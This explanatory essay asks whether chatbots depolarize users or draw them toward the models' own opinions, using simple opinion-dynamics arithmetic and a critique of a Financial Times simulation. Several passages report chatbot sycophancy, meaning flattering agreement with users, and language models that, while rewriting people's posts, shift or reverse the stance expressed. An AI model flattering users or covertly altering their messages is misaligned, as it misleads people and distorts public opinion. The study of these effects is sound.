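# Telling depolarization apart from convergence on a chatbot's own opinions

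## The question and the terms it needs

Many people now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok about politics and current affairs. Each chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a huge body of text to produce likely answers. Commentators and researchers disagree about how this affects public opinion. Some hold that chatbots pull people away from extreme views and bring political camps closer together. Others suspect that users are moving toward the opinions of a few models, so that their beliefs grow more alike. A survey that finds chatbot users less extreme than they were a year earlier fits both accounts.

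This question matters in practice because so many people use chatbots. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, cites OpenAI's figure of more than 1.2 billion weekly users and a Pew survey in which a quarter of American adults reported using chatbots daily. The most common use was searching for information, at 42% of adults.

### A converging medium

The hopeful case took shape in the first three months of 2026. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews sorted communication technologies by their effect on a population's shared sense of reality. Diverging technologies give people more versions of events, and more varied ones, as the printing press did in the sixteenth century and social media does now. Converging technologies give everyone much the same version. His main example is American television news from the 1950s to the 1990s, when NBC, ABC and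 CBS dominated the market. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the sets in use at dinnertime showed one of their newscasts. With so few competitors, none of the three networks gained much by being different.

Matthews thinks chatbots belong with television because they behave in basically the same way for everyone until a user supplies some context, and because rival companies train their models on very similar text. His example is a fatal shooting by an American immigration agent. Users of X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, whether the driver had been trying to run the agent over. Grok said no, which displeased many conservatives in the thread. Matthews found that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

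Matthews acknowledges that the television era wasn't neutral. The networks relied heavily on official sources, and in 1961 the head of CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in the South. Matthews writes that viewers converged "toward an inherently limited and slanted consensus". The comparison therefore allows for a medium that brings people's views together somewhere other than the middle.

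The philosopher Dan Williams made a more political version of the argument in his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (3 March 2026). Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising" to this essay. He argues that social media moved power from experts and gatekeepers to the wider public, and that LLMs "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). His reasons are partly commercial, since AI companies compete to sell expert-level answers, and partisan or false output carries reputational and legal risks. He also thinks a chatbot has advantages over a human expert, because it will keep answering follow-up questions and doesn't talk down to people. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, he calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his own use of LLMs. He expects an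 effect only "at the margin", and thinks a change in immigration policy would very likely do more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in the media.

John Burn-Murdoch tested the idea in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a Financial Times column of 28 March 2026, though he used simulated users instead of people, as James Rosen-Birch pointed out in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch concluded that all the major chatbots nudge people away from the most extreme positions, even when a chatbot knows the user's politics. Grok guided conversations toward the centre-right, which pushed most people rightward and moderated conservative hardliners. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek instead guided conversations toward the centre-left, which pushed most people slightly leftward and moderated the far left.

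Burn-Murdoch reads this as depolarization, but convergence on the model's opinions would look the same. A chatbot that drew everyone toward its own centre-left position would moderate both the far left and the right, and shift the average user to the left.

### The worry about groupthink

Some writers treat depolarization and convergence on a chatbot's opinions as the same effect. The economist Noah Smith, in an essay that Asia Times republished, expects LLMs to be "a force for homogenization and moderation of opinion". He argues that a Democrat who talks politics with other people mostly hears from other Democrats, while a chatbot's training text comes from both parties, so its answers should be "closer to the average of the country" and pull the user toward the middle. This argument assumes that the chatbot's opinions are near the national average, but Burn-Murdoch's results place the models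 to one side or the other. Smith does grant that getting everyone to believe the same thing is different from getting them to believe the correct thing, and that the consensus may be wrong.

By September, the historian Stephen Mihm (2026) was giving the drawbacks as much weight as the benefits in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*. He describes the chatbot as something like a digital Walter Cronkite, after the CBS anchor who closed his broadcasts with "And that's the way it is". Mihm writes that this kind of broadcasting worked well against polarization but also pushed dissident voices to the margins. He sees "a built-in bias toward conventional wisdom" in AI models, and the summary printed with his column warns of "a new kind of groupthink", meaning agreement that survives because nobody voices the alternative.

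In *The revenge of Thomas Friedman*, Semafor's Shelly Banjo (2026) describes asking an unusually well-read acquaintance for the best business books he had read recently. He replied with a list from Claude that began with Thomas Friedman's *The World Is Flat*, from 2005, and continued with other airport classics. The exchange involved no extreme views and made nobody more moderate, but a reader with tastes of his own passed on the model's choices.

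In passages that Hvylya quotes, Williams himself concedes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that LLMs "might reduce epistemic diversity in broader society", meaning the variety of what people believe and how they reason. Before judging whether that variety is worth keeping, one has to know whether it is shrinking and, if so, what people are converging on.

### One population, three outcomes

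In this example, an opinion scale runs from 0 (fully against some policy) to 10 (fully in favour), with its midpoint at 5. Half of a population is at 2 and half is at 8. Four numbers describe this distribution of opinions.

The mean is the average opinion, here 5, and a change in it is a mean shift. Spread is how far opinions lie from the mean. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation (SD), the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Everyone here is 3 points from the mean, so the SD is 3. Extremity, the average distance from the midpoint of the scale, is also 3. The partisan gap is the distance between the two camps' average opinions, 8 minus 2, or 6.

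Suppose everyone spends a year talking to chatbots and extremity falls from 3 to 2. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| | Camp that began at 2 | Camp that began at 8 | Mean | SD | Extremity | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Both camps go a third of the way to 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both camps go a third of the way to 7 | 3.67 | 7.67 | 5.67 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
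| Both camps go all the way to 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Extremity drops by a third, to 2, if the camps move toward each other through the middle. It drops by the same amount if a chatbot that favours the policy draws everyone part of the way toward 7, or if the whole population adopts the chatbot's opinion and no disagreement remains.

Adding the SD and the partisan gap reveals total agreement, because both fall to zero. But they can't distinguish a partial move toward 5 from a partial move toward 7, because they are the same in both cases. The mean differs by two thirds of a point, but a recession or an election campaign could shift it by that much without any chatbot. The table also shows that each camp moves 1 point when the destination is 5, whereas the camp that began at 2 moves five times as far as the camp that began at 8 when the destination is 7. Such uneven movement suggests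 a destination away from the middle, though it could also mean that one camp was easier to persuade.

Extremity and spread are different measures, although they are equal in most of these rows because the camps sit on opposite sides of the midpoint. If half of a population is at 7 and half at 9, and everyone moves down by 2 points, people become more moderate (extremity falls from 3 to 1) but disagree as much as before (the SD stays at 1).

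### Where the model stands and where users stop

The number 7 in the table represents two things. One is the model's position (M), the point on the scale that a chatbot's answers express when it has no information about the user. The other is a fixed point, an opinion that a conversation leaves unchanged. A fixed point attracts users if those on both sides of it move toward it.

In the simplest case, the opinion the chatbot expresses (M) is the same as the fixed point, the opinion at which users stop moving. If the chatbot's answers express 7, users move toward 7, and a user already at 7 stays there. But the two can differ. A chatbot might answer 7 to a stranger, yet always give users the best case against whatever they believe. It would push supporters of the policy down and opponents up, and both might settle around 5. M would be 7 and the fixed point 5, so users would depolarize without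 converging on the chatbot's opinion.

A fixed point can also repel opinions. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, and if it agrees warmly enough, a person at 6 may leave the conversation at 7 while a person at 4 leaves at 3. Someone at exactly 5 would stay there, while everyone else would move further from 5. Brady and Finkel expect something like this in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. They note that the best-known evidence of chatbots reducing conspiracy beliefs came from chatbots that researchers had set up to challenge people. A company that depends on advertising has reason to build a more flattering chatbot, and OpenAI began to depend partly on advertising when it introduced ads to ChatGPT early in 2026. If Brady and Finkel are right, users are neither depolarizing nor converging. Matthews names sycophancy as his largest doubt, although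 he suspects that its worst effects reach only a minority of users after very long exchanges. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?*, still treated the direction of the effect as an open question in October.

### Why both explanations can be true

Depolarization is a fall in extremity or in the partisan gap, regardless of where people end up. Convergence on the model means that users move toward M from whichever side they start. Both can happen in the same population. In the table, the camps that move a third of the way to 7 close a third of the gap between them and also shift the average opinion toward the chatbot's, so it would be odd to ask which of the two "really" happened.

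Either can also occur alone. The contrarian chatbot depolarizes people without drawing them to its own view. For the reverse, suppose a population is split between 4 and 6, and a chatbot at 8 persuades everyone to adopt its position. The SD falls from 1 to 0 while extremity rises from 1 to 3, so people become more alike and more extreme. The partisan gap also closes, so a writer who used "depolarization" to mean a smaller gap would call this a success. Writers therefore need to name the measure whenever they use the word.

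The task is therefore to measure how much depolarization and how much convergence on the model's opinion there is. Some issues can't be used for this. If M is 5 and the population also averages 5, as Smith's reasoning would suggest, moving toward the model is the same as moving toward the middle, and no amount of opinion data will separate the two.

Part of the confusion in the public debate comes from the word "middle". From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) quotes the summary line of Burn-Murdoch's column, which describes LLMs as elevating "expert consensus and moderate views". The line treats the two as close together, though they often aren't. On a scale of agreement with the claim that vaccines cause autism, the expert answer is 0. A chatbot that talks people down from 5 to 0 has made them better informed but, by the definition above, more extreme. The national average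 may differ from both numbers. On a factual question like this one, convergence on the model may just be learning, provided the model is right. No expert answer settles how high taxes should be, so convergence on the model is harder to defend there. Williams's best examples are factual, but Burn-Murdoch's test also included policy preferences.

### Opinions and dislike

Everything so far concerns what people think about an issue. Affective depolarization is a fall in dislike of the other camp, which is a separate matter. A voter at 2 and a neighbour at 8 might each ask a chatbot why anyone would hold the opposite view, keep their positions, and come away thinking better of each other. They might also both end up at 7 on this one policy and still despise each other's party.

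The harm that Brady and Finkel fear is partly of this second sort. They expect flattery to leave users surer of their own beliefs and more convinced of "the idiocy and turpitude of those who believe otherwise". Burn-Murdoch's result doesn't test the second half of that warning, because it rests on questions about policy preferences and sociopolitical beliefs, which don't measure contempt. Measuring contempt requires a direct question, such as how warmly respondents feel toward supporters of the other party. The answers aren't evidence for either explanation of a change in opinion, because M is a position on an issue, and people can come to dislike each other less without moving toward M or the middle.

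## What each explanation predicts after one conversation

Depolarization through the middle and convergence on the model predict different movements for particular users. To find out which users, one needs a rule for how far a person moves in a conversation. Suppose a user covers a fixed share of the distance between their own opinion and the chatbot's reply. That share is the pull weight, w, and the rule is:

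new opinion = (1 − w) × old opinion + w × the model's reply

Here w is the fraction of the distance from their own opinion to the chatbot's reply that a user moves, from 0 if they ignore the reply to 1 if they adopt it outright. Someone who starts at 2, reads a reply at 7, and ends at 3 has moved 1 of the 5 points, so w is 0.2.

The rule comes from opinion dynamics, a field that represents opinions as numbers and updates them with a formula. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) summarizes one of the field's earliest models, the DeGroot model, in which people average their neighbours' opinions until they all agree. In this model, a chatbot is a neighbour that influences people but can't be persuaded by them.

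### The fixed point and the slope

Take the simplest chatbot, which gives every user the same reply, its own position M. The rule then becomes:

new opinion = wM + (1 − w) × old opinion

The new opinion is a straight-line function of the old one, a + b × old opinion, with a = wM and slope b = 1 − w. Two users who start 1 point apart end b points apart, because a is the same for both. Every difference between users is therefore multiplied by b, and so is the SD. The same line gives the new average opinion from the old average.

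At a fixed point x the new opinion equals the old one, so x = a + bx. Moving bx to the left side gives (1 − b)x = a, and hence x = a/(1 − b). For the simple chatbot this works out to wM/w, which is M. Subtracting the fixed point from both sides of the line also shows what happens to everyone else:

new distance from the fixed point = b × old distance from the fixed point

The fixed point therefore attracts if b lies between 0 and 1 and repels if b is above 1.

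If half of a population starts at 2 and half at 8, with M at 7 and w at 0.2, the users at 2 move to 3 (0.8 × 2 + 1.4) and the users at 8 move to 7.8 (0.8 × 8 + 1.4). The mean rises from 5 to 5.4 and the SD falls from 3 to 2.4. If the chatbot instead replied 5 to everybody, the two groups would move to 2.6 and 7.4. The SD would again fall to 2.4, but the mean would stay at 5.

LLMs that talk to each other behave roughly like this. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of LLM agents discussed a topic and typically converged on an attractor, a point that differed by topic. Agents that started further from it shifted more, as the formula predicts, and most of the movement came in the first round. The study plots the attractor (the fixed point) separately from the opinion the model expresses when nobody has assigned it one (M).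 Because the the participants were LLM agents, the study doesn't establish the size of w for people.

### How large the pull might be

Researchers who study advice measure w and call it the "weight of advice". *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reviews literature showing that people generally discount advice and stick too closely to their own first estimate.

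*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports how far people moved toward advice. As part of a university course, 69 participants made forecasts for an imaginary city, such as how many applications a grant programme would receive, then saw a recommendation and could revise their forecasts. On average, they moved 41% of the way toward advice attributed to a personal AI and 44% of the way toward advice attributed to a human expert. The researchers had written all the recommendations beforehand, so no live AI took part. Forecasts have right answers and seldom involve people's identities, so a w of 0.41 is probably too high for political opinions.

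The same experiment casts some doubt on using a single w. A second estimation method, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first guess, put the weight for personal AI at 0.55. The two methods should roughly agree if people always move the same share of the distance toward the advice, so these participants seem to have moved a larger share when the advice was further from their first guess.

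At the other end, w can be close to zero. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, another person or nobody. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet average donations didn't differ between the conditions. This fits a w near zero for decisions that cost money, but doesn't prove it, because the average could also stay the same if stingy and generous donors both moved toward the middle.

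### Five things a conversation could do

A chatbot that always presents both sides as equally strong is in effect answering 5 to everyone, which pulls users toward the midpoint. One that reports what most people think pulls them toward the population's average, as Noah Smith expects. One that argues for its own view pulls them toward M. The slope is 1 − w in all three cases, which differ only in the point users are pulled toward.

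The fourth possibility is an equal push, where everyone moves by the same amount k, perhaps because the chatbot gives them all the same new argument. The line is k + 1 × old opinion, so its slope is 1. The mean shifts by k, the spread stays the same, and there is no fixed point because the formula for it would require dividing by zero.

An equal push can't go on forever on a scale that ends at 10. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) analyses populations of LLMs in which every exchange raises the average opinion by a small constant amount until it reaches the end of the scale. The starting opinions affect only how long this takes. The population ends up in complete agreement, although nothing drew its members toward one another.

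In the fifth case, mirroring, the chatbot repeats each user's own opinion, so nobody moves and every opinion is a fixed point. Some survey evidence is consistent with this. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports a study by the Collective Intelligence Project with over 2,000 participants in 70 countries, in which conversations with AI were nearly three times less likely than social platforms to make users doubt their beliefs. Self-reported doubt is only indirect evidence of whether opinions moved.

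With camps at 2 and 8, the average is also the midpoint of the scale, so the first two cases would look the same. The table instead uses camps at 3 and 9, which have an average of 6 and the same SD of 3. M is 7, w is 0.2, and the equal push is 0.2 points. The last column is for one extra person who starts at 6.5.

| | Camp that began at 3 | Camp that began at 9 | Mean | SD | Person who began at 6.5 |
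|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Pull toward the midpoint (5) | 3.4 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| Pull toward the average (6) | 3.6 | 8.4 | 6 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Pull toward M (7) | 3.8 | 8.6 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Equal push | 3.2 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 3 | 6.7 |
| Mirroring | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6.5 |

The SD distinguishes the three pulls from the equal push and from mirroring, but neither the SD nor extremity distinguishes the pulls from one another. The mean differs between the pulls, but the equal push produces the same mean as the pull toward M.

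### The users between the midpoint and the model

If both camps are equally easy to persuade, the mean can separate the two explanations in the population at 2 and 8, because a pull toward M raises it and a pull toward 5 doesn't. If one camp is easier to persuade, a pull toward 5 can raise the mean too. Suppose the chatbot replies 5 to everyone, the users at 2 have a w of 0.2, and the users at 8 aren't persuaded at all. The lower camp moves to 2.6, the upper camp stays at 8, and the mean rises to 5.3. A researcher who looked only at averages would wrongly conclude that users were converging on the opinion of a chatbot that favoured the policy.

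Someone who starts at 6 gives a clearer answer. With M at 7 and w at 0.2, this person moves to 6.2 under convergence on the model's opinion and to 5.8 under a pull to the midpoint of 5. A stubborn person will move less, but the predicted directions stay opposite for any w between 0 and 1. Users at 2 rise under both explanations and users at 8 fall under both, so the direction they move can't tell the explanations apart. Only people between the midpoint and M move in opposite directions under the two explanations.

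Users beyond M still help rule out an equal push, which would raise people at both 6 and 8. Convergence on the model would raise the person at 6 and lower the person at 8. Of the five cases, only a pull toward M makes them approach each other from both sides of 7.

The test also works under a more realistic view of persuasion. Some models of opinion dynamics add a confidence bound, a distance beyond which people ignore an opinion. *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (2025) adds an AI to such a model, and in one version people consider the AI's opinion only when it falls within their bound. If everyone has a bound of 4 points, a reply at 7 no longer influences the users at 2, while the users at 8 move to 7.8. The mean drops from 5 to 4.9, away from M, even though everyone who moved went toward M. The person at 6 still moves to 6.2.

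This test is difficult because the movements are small. When w is 0.2, a person 1 point away from M moves only 0.2 points, so a study needs many such people. Finding them gets harder as M approaches the midpoint, because fewer people are between the two. If M is exactly 5, there is nobody between them and the test can't be used.

Karlgren (2026), in *Forskare*, reports that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden examined how six large language models respond to political questions, and that five landed in the political middle while one deviated sharply. Models like those five may be common, and for them moderation and convergence would look much the same on an overall left–right scale. The two might look different on single issues, because a model can average 5 by answering 7 on one question and 3 on another. A researcher can therefore look for issues on which the model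 takes a side.

### When the chatbot leans toward its user

So far the chatbot has given the same reply to everyone or simply echoed them. Real chatbots are likely to fall somewhere in between. A simple way to write sycophancy into the rule is:

reply = c + s × the user's opinion

Here s is the fraction of the difference between two users that carries over into the replies they get. If s is 0, the chatbot gives everyone the same reply, and if s is 1, its replies differ as much as its users do. Substituting this reply into the update rule gives a slope of 1 − w(1 − s) and a fixed point of c/(1 − s).

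If c is 3.5 and s is 0.5, a user at 2 gets a reply at 4.5, a user at 8 gets 7.5, and a user at 7 still gets 7. The fixed point stays at 7, but the slope rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so this amount of sycophancy halves every movement without changing its direction. After one conversation, the camps are at 2.5 and 7.9 instead of 3 and 7.8, the SD has fallen only to 2.7, and the person at 6 has moved to 6.1.

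Flattery also makes the numbers harder to interpret. A chatbot that flatters users by this amount and has a pull weight of 0.2 produces the same opinions as one that doesn't flatter and has a pull weight of 0.1. In both cases, a is 0.7 and b is 0.9. Surveys before and after the conversation can't distinguish a flattering chatbot from users who are harder to persuade, so someone has to read the chatbot's replies to tell which it is.

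The fixed point stayed at M in this example because the chatbot shifted its answer from M toward the user. It could instead assume a stranger is at the midpoint, 5, and adjust its answer from there. Suppose it answers 7 to a stranger and adds half a point for each point a user is above 5. A user at 8 then gets a reply of 8.5 and moves up to 8.1. The fixed point is now 9, well above M, so a researcher who assumed that everyone would stop at 7 would misread the result.

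If s is greater than 1, the chatbot exaggerates the differences between its users, and they move away from the fixed point. With c at −2.5 and s at 1.5, a user at 8 hears 9.5 and moves to 8.3, while a user at 2 hears 0.5 and moves to 1.7. The slope is 1.1, the SD grows to 3.3, and only someone at exactly 5 stays in place. Flattery can polarize users' opinions only if s is above 1. Ordinary agreement, with s at or below 1, slows or stops convergence but doesn't drive users apart.

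There is good evidence that s is above 0. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, gave opinionated statements to five chatbots and found that all of them tended to agree, though to different degrees. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in research on chatbots and the 2024 American election, replies tended to change, again to varying degrees, when users offered information such as "I am a Democrat". Neither result shows that s is above 1, because a chatbot can agree with a user at 8 by answering 7.5, which still draws the user slightly toward the middle.

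### Repeated conversations and the opinions people keep

Someone who asks a chatbot about politics once will often do so again. If the same rule applies each time, every conversation multiplies a user's distance from M by 0.8, so about 11% of that distance remains after ten conversations. The population that began at 2 and 8 ends at 6.46 and 7.11, with a mean of 6.79 and an SD of 0.32. People now hold nearly identical opinions, but extremity has fallen only from 3 to about 1.8.

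That forecast assumes that people forget where they started. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, an extension of the DeGroot model, drops this assumption and lets people stay attached to their original opinion. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) gives the equation for a whole network of people. For a single user and a chatbot it reduces to:

next opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × [(1 − w) × current opinion + w × M]

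The anchoring λ is the weight the user keeps on the original opinion no matter how many conversations follow. The definition of λ varies in the literature. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of the field, uses it for a person's susceptibility to others, so λ = 0.3 here corresponds to λ = 0.7 there.

To find where a user ends up, set the next opinion equal to the current one and solve. The share of the original spread that survives for good is:

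λ / (λ + w(1 − λ))

With λ at 0.3 and w at 0.2, this is 0.3/0.44, or about 68%. Each person now settles somewhere between their own starting point and M. Users who began at 2 settle near 3.6, and those who began at 8 settle near 7.7. The mean stops at 5.64 and the SD at 2.05, however long they keep talking. Even a weak anchor, with λ at 0.1, preserves 36% of the spread.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a similar structure for writing style. Each writer drifts toward a target that mixes the writer's anchor with the model's language, and the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor at each step. As long as the model stays the same, the differences between writers' targets remain.

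A study of one conversation can't detect anchoring. With λ at 0.3 and w at 0.2, users at 2 and 8 move to 2.7 and 7.86 after one conversation. Users with no anchoring and a w of 0.14 would move to the same positions. After ten conversations, the SD is 0.66 without anchoring and 2.05 with it. Anyone who multiplies a one-conversation effect to predict the effect of years of use assumes that λ is zero.

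### The Financial Times simulation

Burn-Murdoch's test in the Financial Times uses the same arithmetic and is still influential in the debate. Kotran wrote in November that it first inspired his thinking on the subject.

According to Hvylya, Burn-Murdoch took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and had each chatbot discuss each topic several times with simulated users. Half of these users had no political background, and half had a persona based on the beliefs of real Americans. He matched simulated users to chatbots using YouGov data on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

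James Rosen-Birch describes the last step in his critique in UnHerd. He writes that Burn-Murdoch calculated each final opinion as a weighted average, with 80% on the simulated user's initial position and 20% on the chatbot's reply. Hvylya's summary doesn't mention any weighting, so this detail comes only from a critic, and objections to the weighting hold only if he described it correctly.

If he did, the simulation is the update rule with w set at 0.2 by hand. The simulated users, themselves LLMs, never chose how far to move. And a rule of this kind reduces the spread by construction. The SD of a sum can't exceed the sum of the SDs, so:

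new SD ≤ 0.8 × SD of the users + 0.2 × SD of the replies

Whenever the replies vary less than the users do, the right-hand side is smaller than the users' original SD, and the spread must fall. Replies that ignore the user reduce the spread even when they vary as much as the users do. If a chatbot answered 2 or 8 with equal probability to each user in the population at 2 and 8, the rule would cut the SD from 3 to about 2.5, and a chart of the results would show people becoming less divided.

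The finding about extreme users is nearly automatic for the same reason. On a scale from 0 to 10, a person at 10 who gives a chatbot's reply 20% of the weight in their new opinion will move inward unless the reply is also at 10. A chatbot could have failed Burn-Murdoch's test at the ends of the scale only by fully endorsing the most extreme position.

The construction also explains why opinions in the FT charts still had two peaks after the nudge, rather than forming a bell curve around a moderate position. The blog From Arse to Elbow raised this question and suggested that a chatbot's tendency to agree with users weakens its effect on them. But under this rule, two peaks would remain even if the chatbot weren't sycophantic. Giving everyone the same reply with a weight of 20% shrinks all distances between opinions by a fifth and keeps the shape of the distribution, so there are still two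 camps, slightly closer together. The remaining peaks are therefore not evidence of sycophancy, or evidence against a slow convergence on the model's opinion.

Rosen-Birch's main complaint is about where the 20% came from. Burn-Murdoch cited a study of machine persuasion in the journal Science. Rosen-Birch's description of it matches *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which chatbots told to persuade people of a chosen stance shifted their views by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The study does not show that people generally move a fifth of the way toward whatever a chatbot says. The 20% might come from the fact that someone at 50 who moves 9.4 points toward 100 has covered 19% of the distance. But that calculation assumes the chatbot's reply sits at the end of the scale, and it applies the effect of a chatbot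 trying to persuade to one that is only answering questions. Rosen-Birch adds that a model can't persuade everyone on contentious subjects.

He also objects to using one LLM's response to another as a stand-in for a person's response, and other research gives him some support. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* cites work finding that LLM agents told to argue a perspective drift toward the model's own biases. In *DEBATE* (2025), simulated participants converged more than real ones did. If Burn-Murdoch calculated the final opinions by formula, this excess convergence affects his results less than the drift does, because a persona that drifts toward the model before the conversation begins would still give the simulation the wrong starting opinions.

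Rosen-Birch seems to go too far in writing that Burn-Murdoch completely ignores sycophancy. Hvylya reports that the moderating effect held even when the chatbots had information about a user's politics. This is the most valuable part of the FT's result, because it concerns the chatbots' replies and doesn't depend on the 80/20 rule. If a chatbot with that information still gives hardliners moderate replies, s is probably below 1. The slope 1 − w(1 − s) is then below 1 for any positive w, whether 0.2 or 0.02. An arbitrary weight would make the size of the FT's effect unreliable, but users would still move closer together as long as real people move at all toward what they read.

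Whether users converge on the midpoint or on the chatbot's own position also depends on the replies, and the FT's findings lean toward the chatbot's own position. Grok's replies pushed most users in the opposite direction from those of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. If all the chatbots pulled toward one midpoint, they would push similar users in the same direction. But Burn-Murdoch matched users to chatbots by party preference, so some of the contrast could come from differences between the chatbots' users. The replies to users without a persona would help settle this, since they come close to showing M for each chatbot on each of the 61 topics. A reader could then check what happened to users between M and the midpoint.

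From Arse to Elbow also questions where the midpoint lies. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch on Bluesky, its author concluded that the source data exaggerated the differences between Democratic and Republican voters, and that the "far left" position was essentially Barack Obama's. Stretching or relabelling the scale wouldn't change which users are to the left or right of a chatbot's replies, so the directions of the nudges would stay the same. But the replies might no longer count as moderate, because that depends on where the survey's centre is.

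## What happens when users influence each other and models change

The rule for a single conversation doesn't account for people talking to each other as well as to chatbots, so that a nudge to one person can reach many others. It also doesn't account for companies retraining and reconfiguring their models, which can shift the point that users move toward. Both affect what researchers can infer from a measured change in the mean or the spread.

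### Averaging, with and without an anchor

In the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of it and the opinions they hear. Each person's weights stay the same from round to round and add up to 1.

Suppose Ann's opinion starts at 2 and Ben's at 8. In each round, Ann gives equal weight to her own opinion and Ben's, while Ben gives three quarters of the weight to his own and a quarter to Ann's. After one round Ann is at 5 and Ben at 6.5. After two they are at 5.75 and 6.13, and they eventually converge on 6. This consensus is a weighted average of their starting opinions, in which Ben's counts twice as much as Ann's because he gives her opinion half the weight she gives his.

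If these people also hear a chatbot that always gives the same answer, M, they all end up at M. The weight they give the chatbot affects only how long this takes. Even with a weight of 1%, the largest distance from M shrinks by at least 1% in every round.

Real groups often go on disagreeing, which the DeGroot model can't explain if everyone is connected. The anchored version that Friedkin and Johnsen set out in *Social influence and opinions* (1990) can explain it. With many people instead of one user and a chatbot, the rule becomes:

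next opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of the opinions heard

With the anchoring λ at 0.3, Ann settles at 4.55 and Ben at 6.73, so they never agree. The DeGroot model is the limiting case as λ approaches zero. Friedkin and Johnsen also show that when one person influences another and never moves in return, the second person covers a constant share of the distance between them, as a user does with a chatbot in the one-conversation rule.

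Sociologists had long explained conformity and lasting conflict with rival theories. Friedkin and Johnsen argued that one process can produce either, depending on who influences whom. The anchored model also has some experimental support. In a 2017 paper cited in *Countering Election Sway* (2025), Friedkin and Francesco Bullo describe it as the only framework of its kind that researchers have tested consistently on human subjects.

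### An AI that edits what people say to each other

An AI can influence a network without discussing politics with anyone. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a feature that rewrote users' posts, and X has a button that asks Grok to explain someone else's post. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when tools like these alter an opinion on its way from writer to reader.

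Nine language models rewrote human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, with instructions to keep the writer's voice and meaning. Text classifiers then scored each original and its rewrite from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models shifted the opinions expressed in the texts in consistent directions. In one set of posts, Google's Gemma 3 12B moved texts toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the shift may come from a tendency to use upbeat wording.

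The averages leave out posts that changed sides entirely, because few users would publish a post that contradicts their views. Such reversals were common on some topics. Gemma turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts in favour of it, and fewer than 1% went the other way. A newer OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, reversed 19% of the posts against feminism. Some reversals seem to have happened because the model missed sarcasm. One post mocked alarm about summer ice and called climate change a hoax, and a Mistral model turned it into an earnest warning about the Arctic.

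Tsirtsis and colleagues also prompted the models for their own statements on each topic, which is one way to find M. Across models and topics, the correlation between a model's stated opinion and the bias in its editing was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about 17% of the variation in editing bias (0.41 squared). On atheism, the models' statements were favourable, but their edits tended to turn posts against it. A researcher who finds M by asking a model for its opinion therefore can't assume that the model's edits push people toward M.

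### The neutral point and the lasting shift

To follow the edits through a network, Tsirtsis and colleagues first treat them as a straight line:

opinion that others read = k × writer's opinion + (1 − k) × neutral point

Here k is the share of an opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, not the equal push k from the earlier example. The neutral point is the opinion that the AI does not change. If k is 0.8 and the neutral point is 7, a writer at 2 appears to readers to be at 3, and a writer at 8 appears to be at 7.8. This has the same effect as adding an "invisible neighbor" whom everyone hears and whose opinion always stays at 7.

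If the population's mean is 5, the first round of editing adds (1 − k) × (7 − 5), or 0.4, to the average opinion in the posts people read, which is the one-off bias. Readers then move toward what they read and write their next posts from their new opinions, and the AI edits those posts too.

The process ends when the mean stops changing. Suppose everyone has the same anchoring and exerts the same total influence, as in a network where friends influence each other equally. The mean then follows the same rule as a single person:

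final mean = λ × original mean + (1 − λ) × [k × final mean + (1 − k) × neutral point]

Solving for the final mean and subtracting the original one gives:

lasting shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − k))

With λ at 0.3 and k at 0.8, the fraction is 0.7/0.44, or 1.59. A one-off bias of 0.4 becomes a lasting shift of about 0.64, and the mean settles at 5.64. An anchored population that talks directly to a chatbot with an opinion of 7 and a pull weight of 0.2 ends at the same mean, so you can't tell from the mean whether people consulted an AI or only read posts that one had edited.

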